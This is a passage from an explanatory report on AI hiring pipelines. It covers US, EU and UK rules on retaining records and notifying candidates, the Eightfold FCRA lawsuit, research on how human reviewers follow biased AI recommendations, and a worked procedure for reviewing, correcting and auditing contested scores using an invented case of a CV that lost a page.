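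In the invented case, the candidate could use the right to correct data to ask for the CV's second page to be restored, because a CV with half its text missing is inaccurate personal data. But the law doesn't require anyone to correct scores, so the zero for SQL could stay.

The human review would help here, and Colorado defines it more precisely than the UK does. The reviewer must be trained for the review and have the authority to change the decision, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. The original PDF is primary evidence, and anyone who read it would see the SQL experience. However, candidates can't sue if the employer skips the review, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

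### New York City and the notice laws

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools, since July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool and tell them which qualifications the tool will assess.

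The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's rules define this phrase narrowly, so a score that a recruiter treats as one factor among several may not be covered.

Local Law 144 wouldn't have required the employer to keep the text, and the bias audit it requires probably wouldn't have revealed the fault. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or highly scores people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the document reader loses pages equally often for every group, the comparison will look normal. The candidate can at least ask about the employer's data retention policy to learn how soon they would need to complain.

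Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. The state proposed detailed rules for these notices in May and withdrew them in June. Starting in October 2027, Connecticut will require notices that name the tool and explain how it assesses personal data. A notice can prompt someone to ask questions while the records still exist, but it doesn't require the employer to keep them.

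### Kistler v. Eightfold: is a match score a consumer report?

A US lawsuit could give applicants much stronger rights without any new law. Eightfold sells hiring software that scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they match a job. In January 2026, two applicants, Kistler and Bhaumik, sued the company in California. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), they argue that the score is a "consumer report", the legal category that covers credit reports and background checks. Unlike the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday*, they don't have to prove discrimination.

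The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 defines a consumer report broadly, as information from a "consumer reporting agency" that bears on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or similar matters, and that a business uses to judge whether they are eligible for credit, insurance or a job. A consumer reporting agency is a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers, for a fee, to supply such reports to others.

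The complaint alleges that Eightfold combines applications with data from career sites, social media and other online sources, and that employers often discard low-scoring candidates before a person looks at them. If this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, the following rules apply.

| Stage | What the FCRA requires |
|---|---|
| Before the report | The employer tells the applicant about it in a separate document and gets written permission |
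| Before a rejection based on it | The employer gives the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights |
| On request | The agency shows the applicant their file |
| After a dispute | The agency investigates, normally within 30 days, and corrects or deletes anything inaccurate or that it can't verify |

Eightfold denies being such an agency. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company argued in its April motion to dismiss that it makes software employers use internally to analyse information applicants have provided. It later argued that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

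In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees the FCRA, issued guidance on hiring scores. It said that a company could be "assembling" or "evaluating" consumer information if its scores drew on data from any source other than the employer receiving them. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025. The statute is unchanged, but the applicants can no longer rely on the guidance as the agency's current view.

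Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote about the case around the start of September, so no court had yet accepted or rejected the theory. If she lets the case continue, the applicants will still have to prove what data Eightfold used.

A narrow win for the applicants might not help the candidate in the invented case, because the pipeline in that case read only the CV. The applicants could reply that the statute says "assembling or evaluating", and that scoring a CV is evaluating it. The legal risk is higher for agentic products that search the web for candidates. A vendor that doesn't need the search results could reduce that risk by turning the search off.

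The FCRA wouldn't have required the vendor to keep the extracted text for any fixed period, but it might have made long retention unnecessary. The candidate would have received a copy of the report in May, before the rejection, and seen that the pipeline had found no SQL experience. They could have disputed that finding within days, while the vendor still had the full trace. If the vendor had already deleted the text and couldn't verify the zero, it would have had to remove or correct that entry.

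### Choosing a retention period

The table puts the laws already in force first. It leaves out the FCRA, which may not apply to hiring scores.

| Jurisdiction and law | Record to keep | Minimum period | Candidate's right | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal hiring rules | Applications and other hiring records | 1 year | None to see them | Yes |
| EU, GDPR | None specified | None | Copy and correction of data; safeguards for automated decisions | 2018 |
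| New York City, Local Law 144 | None for individual scores | None | Notice, and information about data and retention | 2023 |
| California, employment regulations | Applications, criteria and system data | 4 years | None to see them | 1 October 2025 |
| UK, automated decisions | None specified | None | Information, human intervention and a way to contest | 5 February 2026 |
| EU, AI Act, Article 86 | None specified | None | Explanation of the decision | 2 August 2026, but disputed |
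| California, privacy rules on automated decisions | Requests and replies | 2 years | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out unless an exception applies | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Proof of compliance | 3 years | Description, correction of data and human review | 1 January 2027, unless delayed |
| EU, AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs | 6 months | Notice that the employer uses the system | 2 December 2027 |

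No single retention period suits an employer that hires in all these places. Deleting everything after six months breaks California's rule, but an employer that keeps everything for four years may struggle to explain to a European regulator why it still needs the CVs of people it rejected in 2026. The vendor's software should therefore let the employer set the period by vacancy or by candidate location.

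Where the law sets no minimum, the retention period should at least cover the time a candidate has to bring a claim, plus a margin for late complaints. The employer's retention policy should also name the extracted text, because a policy that covers only "application documents" may preserve the PDF but let the software delete everything the pipeline made from it.

Colorado counts the retention period from the decision, and California counts it from the record or the decision, whichever is later, but many storage systems count from the day they created the file. If a pipeline reads a CV in May and the employer rejects the candidate in September, such a system would delete the extracted text four months too early.

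## How well does human review work, and how should it be run?

Several of these laws give a rejected candidate a human review. In the invented case, a reviewer who opened the original PDF would have found the page about SQL, but one who looked only at the score and the software's summary would probably have confirmed the rejection.

### Employers who think a person decides

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to over 30 employers about automated hiring and concluded that many were probably making decisions by software alone. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most thought their tools only supported decisions, mainly because they believed a person was meaningfully involved, but the evidence the ICO saw suggested that in practice nobody was.

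The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding doesn't give a rate for the whole country. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than the rest.

The finding also casts doubt on what employers say in surveys about human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without it. Some of the other 79% may have counted a recruiter approving a list of rejections without reading it as human review.

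Under the ICO's test, as summarised by the law firm DLA Piper, a person must have real influence before the decision takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A recruiter who approves 300 rejections with one click fails this test, even if the job description gives them authority to change decisions. A recruiter who reads the CV only after the rejection email has gone out also fails, although that later review may still help the candidate.

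The ICO also expects employers to involve people consistently for all candidates at the same stage. If software scores 1,000 applications and a recruiter carefully reads only the 100 with the highest scores, the other 900 candidates are rejected without human involvement.

DLA Piper says employers can either provide meaningful human involvement for every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and adopt the legal safeguards. It expects many employers with large numbers of applicants to choose the safeguards. These include human review on request, but the firm says the ICO's guidance gives little detail on how to run these reviews.

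### What people do with biased recommendations

Wilson and colleagues tested how closely people follow a biased AI. Their 528 participants, recruited online, read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Four of the CVs were about equally good, two from White candidates and two from candidates of one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth described experience in a different occupation. Anyone who avoided the fifth CV had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

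The researchers simulated the AI, so they could set its bias exactly. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| No bias | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
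| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the extreme bias only a little. The recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

These figures probably overstate how easily an AI can mislead a reviewer about a plain fact. The four good candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate, and may have used its recommendation to break a tie. They might not have accepted a zero for SQL if the CV in front of them described years of SQL work.

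In 345 of the 2,300 trials (15%), participants chose the candidate from the wrong occupation, whom the AI never recommended. This result is less prominent but more relevant to factual errors. The researchers treated these choices as failures of attention and left them out of the analysis, which an employer can't do with its own reviewers' mistakes.

People can also partly correct a bias without noticing it. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), 260 German speakers checked an algorithm's scores for applicants to two technology jobs and could raise or lower each one. For half the participants, the algorithm scored Turkish applicants 10% lower than equally qualified German ones and left them off the final lists.

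When the researchers then asked whether the algorithm had favoured Germans, only 54 of the 130 people who had seen the biased scores (42%) said yes. Fifteen of the 130 who had seen fair scores also said yes, so some of the 54 may have been guessing.

Participants changed the biased scores more than the fair ones. Overall, they lowered the scores of German applicants and raised those of Turkish ones. But those who made larger changes were no more likely to report a bias. A reviewer can evidently correct several scores one at a time without noticing the pattern, so somebody also has to look at the corrections together.

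Each of these participants saw only four Turkish applicants, which is very few for spotting a pattern. Most were also not recruiters, and professionals may behave differently. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) describes a study in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with fair or biased AI recommendations. They largely ignored the AI. But they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, according to the European Commission, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

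Wilson and colleagues' participants followed nearly all the advice and the European professionals followed little of it, but neither group was good at telling which advice was sound. So training reviewers to trust the software less would not be enough. They need information that shows them which scores are wrong, and time to use it.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers do better when they spend more time. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), 70 people without technical training used a tool for assessing fairness. Most correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and time spent was the only significant predictor of success. Careful people may simply take longer, so this doesn't prove that giving everyone more time would help.

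### Recruiters, an algorithm, or both

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of recruiters' work on 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. The software first offers them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip.

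Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means parity. If recruiters contacted 0.8% of the women and 1% of the men, the ratio would be 0.8.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| The AI alone (its top candidates) | 0.699 |
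| Recruiters who used the list and then searched themselves | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates from the recruiters' own search | 0.876 |

Recruiters improved on the AI's list when they chose from it, but their selections were still less balanced than when they worked alone. The advantage of combining recruiters with the AI came from the searches the recruiters made afterwards.

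The recruiters chose when to use the AI, partly based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it looked, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed from the start. The ratio also compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database, qualified or not, so it can't show that recruiters found better candidates. Kaya works for Jobindex, though some of the results don't favor its software.

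Two working conditions at Jobindex may have helped. The search results hide names, photos, dates of birth and gender. The recruiters could also search the whole database, so they didn't depend on what the AI showed them. A reviewer of a contested score needs the same independence, which means access to the original application.

Balance also improved between search and contact. When recruiters worked without the AI, the ratio rose from 0.687 for candidates they saw in the search results to 0.813 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny explains the improvement.

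### Would linked evidence help?

Showing reviewers the CV passage behind each criterion judgment seems sensible, but the experiments above don't show whether it makes them more accurate. Wilson and colleagues gave participants recommendations, and Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach gave them scores. Neither study tested showing participants a judgment on each criterion with a supporting quotation from the CV.

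Research on explanations in general is mixed. Wilson and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice, and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation. One study found that explanations were more valuable when the task was difficult. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in their framework for human oversight, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, that explanations do not guarantee that people will understand a system or intervene reliably.

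The advantage of a quotation over a general explanation is that a reviewer can check it against the CV in seconds. It should help most when the model relied on the wrong passage. It will probably help least when the pipeline found no evidence, as with SQL in the invented case, because the reviewer then has to open the original PDF anyway.

### Reviewing a contested score

For a single disputed score, the review below decides what the candidate should have received. It can run at the same time as the technical investigation described earlier, which looks for the faulty step.

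1. The employer appoints a reviewer who knows the job and did not make or approve the first decision.
2. The reviewer receives the original application, the vacancy and the version of the rubric that applied at the time. The software hides the AI's scores, the recruiter's notes and, where possible, the candidate's name.
3. The reviewer scores each requirement and notes the passage that supports the score.
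4. The software locks these scores and then reveals the pipeline's.
5. The reviewer compares the two sets requirement by requirement, and returns to the application wherever they differ substantially.
6. The reviewer reads the candidate's objection and asks the candidate about anything still unclear.
7. The reviewer upholds or changes the result and records the reason, with a name and date.

In the invented case, the comparison might look like this.

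| Requirement | Weight | Pipeline | Reviewer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backend experience | 0.30 | 80 | 75 | Keep 80 |
| REST APIs | 0.25 | 70 | 70 | Keep 70 |
| SQL | 0.25 | 0 | 76 | Change to 76; see page 2 of the PDF |
| Automated testing | 0.20 | 60 | 65 | Keep 60 |
| Total | 1.00 | 53.5 | 72.0 | 72.5 |

The reviewer leaves the five-point differences alone, because two competent people could easily differ by that much. The SQL score is different because the reviewer can point to a page that contradicts it. The employer should decide in advance how large a difference calls for a second look, or reviewers will be tempted to make small changes to scores until a sympathetic candidate passes.

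Scoring before seeing the AI's score is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people start from a figure they have been shown and adjust it too little. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that anchoring may explain why participants changed scores less for the software developer job than for the more familiar manager job. They didn't compare reviewers who saw a score with reviewers who didn't, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. Hiding the score has little downside, however, because the reviewer sees it a few minutes later.

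Seeing an AI's list first can help recruiters who are looking for more people to contact, because it can suggest kinds of candidate they hadn't considered. In the Jobindex results, recruiters who saw the AI's list first went on to produce the most balanced lists. A reviewer checking one SQL score gains nothing similar from seeing the AI's zero first.

The candidate's objection can also anchor the reviewer's judgment, so the reviewer reads it late. But a reviewer who handles only complaints still knows that every application was rejected and that the rejection is disputed. To avoid this, the employer can mix in a few undisputed applications for the same vacancy, including some that passed. This takes more time, but it also shows whether the reviewer applies a more lenient standard than the pipeline applied to the other candidates.

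The reviewer needs both formal authority to change the result and a way to change it in the software. Some products have offered no override. A manager should not be able to reverse the reviewer's decision without recording their own reason.

That authority includes having enough time to review. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. An employer that counts completed reviews per hour rewards reviewers for agreeing with the software, because they can agree without citing a passage or explaining their decision. Requiring a reason for upholding a score as well as for changing it removes some of the difference in effort. The reason should be one that another person can check, such as "Read both pages; the only database work is a two-day course," rather than "Agree with AI."

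### Dividing the work

One person reviewing one score can't tell whether the pipeline has a wider fault. Gaube and colleagues give an example in which three roles share oversight of an AI system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. The system was trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, particularly for people whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores.

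| Role in the example | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Each applicant's sound quality and transcription errors | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician | Performance over time and between groups | Warn the others, or stop the AI |
| Compliance officer | Whether reported problems are fairness issues | Warn the others, stop the AI and suggest solutions |

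The hiring manager gets a warning when a transcript is likely to be bad. This is better than asking someone to look out for errors in general, because the manager knows which applicant to check and why. A CV pipeline could likewise warn the recruiter when page counts don't match, which might have prevented the rejection in the invented case.

Gaube and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and did not test whether it catches more errors. An employer would also have to fill some gaps in it. The hiring manager both uses the scores and oversees them, so a disputed score would need another reviewer. All three people intervene at their own discretion, with no set error level at which they must act. Applicants have no procedure for contesting a score.

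Filling in the example revealed that when two people are formally responsible for oversight, each may assume the other is doing it. An employer can reduce this risk by naming one person who must close each complaint and by setting a trigger for action. For instance, the employer could require the technician to investigate after three corrections to the same requirement in a month, even if each reviewer thought the error was a one-off.

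### Putting a wrong result right

Correcting a candidate's score does little for them if nothing else changes. The laws covered earlier mostly concern information and review, and largely leave the employer to decide what to do when a review finds an error. The employer should decide this before the first complaint, because being generous will be harder once a particular vacancy has been filled.

If the vacancy is still open, the employer should put the candidate back at the stage they would have reached. In the invented case, that means the shortlist rather than a job offer, because nobody knows how the interview would have gone. The interviewers don't need to know about the complaint, and some might hold it against the candidate.

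If the employer has already filled the job, it usually can't fairly dismiss the person who got it. It can offer the rejected candidate an interview for the next similar vacancy without another screening. It should also tell the candidate that the rejection was based on an error, because someone who believes they were rejected for lacking SQL might spend months on a course they don't need.

Correcting the record takes more than replacing 53.5 with 72.5. The correction also has to reach every place that used the old score:

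- the employer's applicant-tracking system, if it holds a separate copy;
- other vacancies, if the software reused the candidate's profile for them;
- any assistant that learns from recruiters' decisions, since it may have treated the rejection as a sign of what the recruiter wants.

If the cause was a faulty document reader, the other affected candidates need the same remedies. In the example used earlier, a search found 140 CVs with missing pages. The employer should contact everyone whose result changes, without waiting for complaints. A short message is enough if it says what went wrong, what the corrected result is and what the employer is offering.

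Some cases have no good remedy. If 15 of the 140 should have been shortlisted for a job that somebody else now holds, the employer can't give all of them what they lost. It can at least tell them they should have been shortlisted, and use the same rule to decide what to offer each of them, so that the people who argue hardest don't get the best offers.

### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

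An employer can't judge its reviewers by how often they override the AI. An override rate of 2% may mean that the pipeline is excellent or that nobody is reading the CVs. To find out, the employer has to know which evaluations are wrong, and the easiest way is to insert errors into some of them deliberately.

Suppose the employer prepares 50 test evaluations, each with one deliberate error, and mixes them into the reviewers' normal work. The reviewers know that tests take place but not which cases are tests. If they find 30 of the 50 errors, the catch rate is 60%. The true rate is probably between 46% and 72%, by the interval formula used earlier for repeated runs.

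The total matters less than which errors the reviewers miss. Here is an invented set of results.

| Deliberate error | Caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A page missing from the extracted text | 3 |
| A passage that doesn't support the finding | 8 |
| A misread requirement | 7 |
| A missing qualification marked as present | 4 |
| A wrong weight or cutoff | 8 |

Ten cases of each type give only a rough estimate, but these reviewers seem much better at checking what is on the screen than at noticing that something is missing. More training might help, but a program that counts pages would be a cheaper and more reliable way to catch missing ones. The reviewers could then spend their time on judgments that a program can't check.

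The test must also include correct evaluations, because otherwise a reviewer who changed every result would appear perfect. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which a person must pick out real signs of trouble from everything else. Performance then has two parts: the share of errors caught and the share of correct results wrongly changed. For the bias question in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment, those shares were 42% and 12%.

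False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 real evaluations are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of errors but also change 10% of correct results. They would catch 12 errors and change 98 correct results.

| | Evaluations | Changed by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Correct | 980 | 98 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 |

Of the 110 changes, 12 correct a real error. The other 98 introduce new errors, although many may be too small to affect who gets shortlisted. This is a strong reason to require reviewers to cite a passage for every change, and to have a second person confirm changes that move a candidate across the cutoff.

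Adding reviewers is less effective than it looks. If two people each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would catch 84%, since both would miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. But if both read the same one-page text, both will miss any error that appears only on the second page. The 84% figure also assumes that neither person checks less carefully because the other is also checking.

An employer can use the same test to find out whether linked passages help, by showing the passages to only half of the reviewers. With 50 errors in each group, the test could reliably detect only a large effect, because the margin of error for a difference between, say, 60% and 75% is about 18 percentage points. With 150 errors in each group, the margin falls to about 10 points.

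The test cases should be invented applications or altered copies of real ones, and the software must remove them before any decisions go out. They should also arrive at ordinary times, including busy ones, because a catch rate measured only when work is quiet will be too high. At Jobindex, for example, recruiters are told to spend less time on each vacancy when work is heavy.

### What review costs

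A reviewer who spends three minutes on each of 1,000 applications needs 50 hours. At an assumed $40 an hour, that costs $2,000, or $2 per application.

Three minutes per CV is long by the standards of ordinary recruiting. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites a study of software engineering jobs in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. At that speed, 1,000 applications would take under nine hours. But three minutes is barely enough to read 700 words once, so a reviewer with a full two-page CV would have little time left to score four requirements and compare the scores with the pipeline's findings.

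Human review also finds few errors for the time it takes. If 1,000 evaluations contain 20 errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, they find 12 errors in 50 hours, or about one every four hours. An employer may benefit more from fewer, better reviews.

| Applications reviewed | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested scores | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Scores within five points of the cutoff | 150 | 3 | 7.5 |
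| Random sample of other rejections | 100 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 270 | | 22.5 |

The numbers are assumptions, but the proportions are reasonable. Contested scores get the full procedure. Scores near the cutoff get a short check because small errors there change decisions. Only the random sample can find large errors that nobody complained about, such as the zero for SQL. That error put the candidate 6.5 points below the cutoff, too far away to get the short check.

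If 2% of the rejections are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones they see, reviewing a sample of 100 has about a 70% chance of finding at least one error. One error is enough to start a search for others with the same cause. The sample should also include a few high-scoring candidates, to find errors in candidates' favour.

Under the cheaper plan, most rejections happen without human involvement, so UK law would require the employer to treat them as automated decisions and provide the safeguards. This is more honest than paying someone to approve 1,000 results too quickly to review them properly, and it may also serve candidates better.

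### Are human reviewers any better?

One objection to human review is that people are inconsistent and biased too. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment in which CVs with White names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. Webster describes an audit in which Black graduates of universities such as Harvard and Stanford got only as many employer responses as White graduates of much less selective universities. In the pooled studies of selection mentioned earlier, experts' overall judgments predicted job performance less well than a simple formula did.

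Good software can make reviewers worse. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI. When they had higher-quality AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, apparently because they stopped paying attention. If so, reviewers may become less useful as pipelines improve and make fewer errors.

The objection is a good reason not to let a reviewer replace the AI's overall impression with their own, since that would swap one unreliable judgment for another. It is weaker against the review described above, in which the reviewer checks whether a document contains evidence for a requirement and the formula adds up the score. Reviewers can get this wrong too, but they have to point to a passage, which someone else can check.

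An employer should test the reviewers for the same faults it looks for in the pipeline. It can give the same application to two reviewers who don't confer, or to the same reviewer a month apart. If the two SQL scores typically differ by 15 points, a 10-point disagreement with the AI is weak evidence that the AI is wrong. The employer can also check whether reviewers change results in favour of some groups more often than others.

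Zhao and Wei report that none of the 40 works in their review establishes that a system can safely make final employment decisions by itself. This doesn't prove that such a system would be unsafe, and for routine scoring, a well-tested pipeline might be more consistent than a tired recruiter.

The check on a contested score has to be independent of whatever caused the error. A person or a second AI reading only the same extracted text would also have given a zero. A second AI with its own document reader might have found the missing page, and an employer could reasonably use one to decide which applications a person should review.

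The candidate is also independent of the pipeline and usually knows the CV better than anyone. Before a rejection becomes final, the employer could send each candidate the pipeline's findings and allow a few days for corrections. Some candidates will exaggerate, so a reviewer still has to check their replies against the original application.
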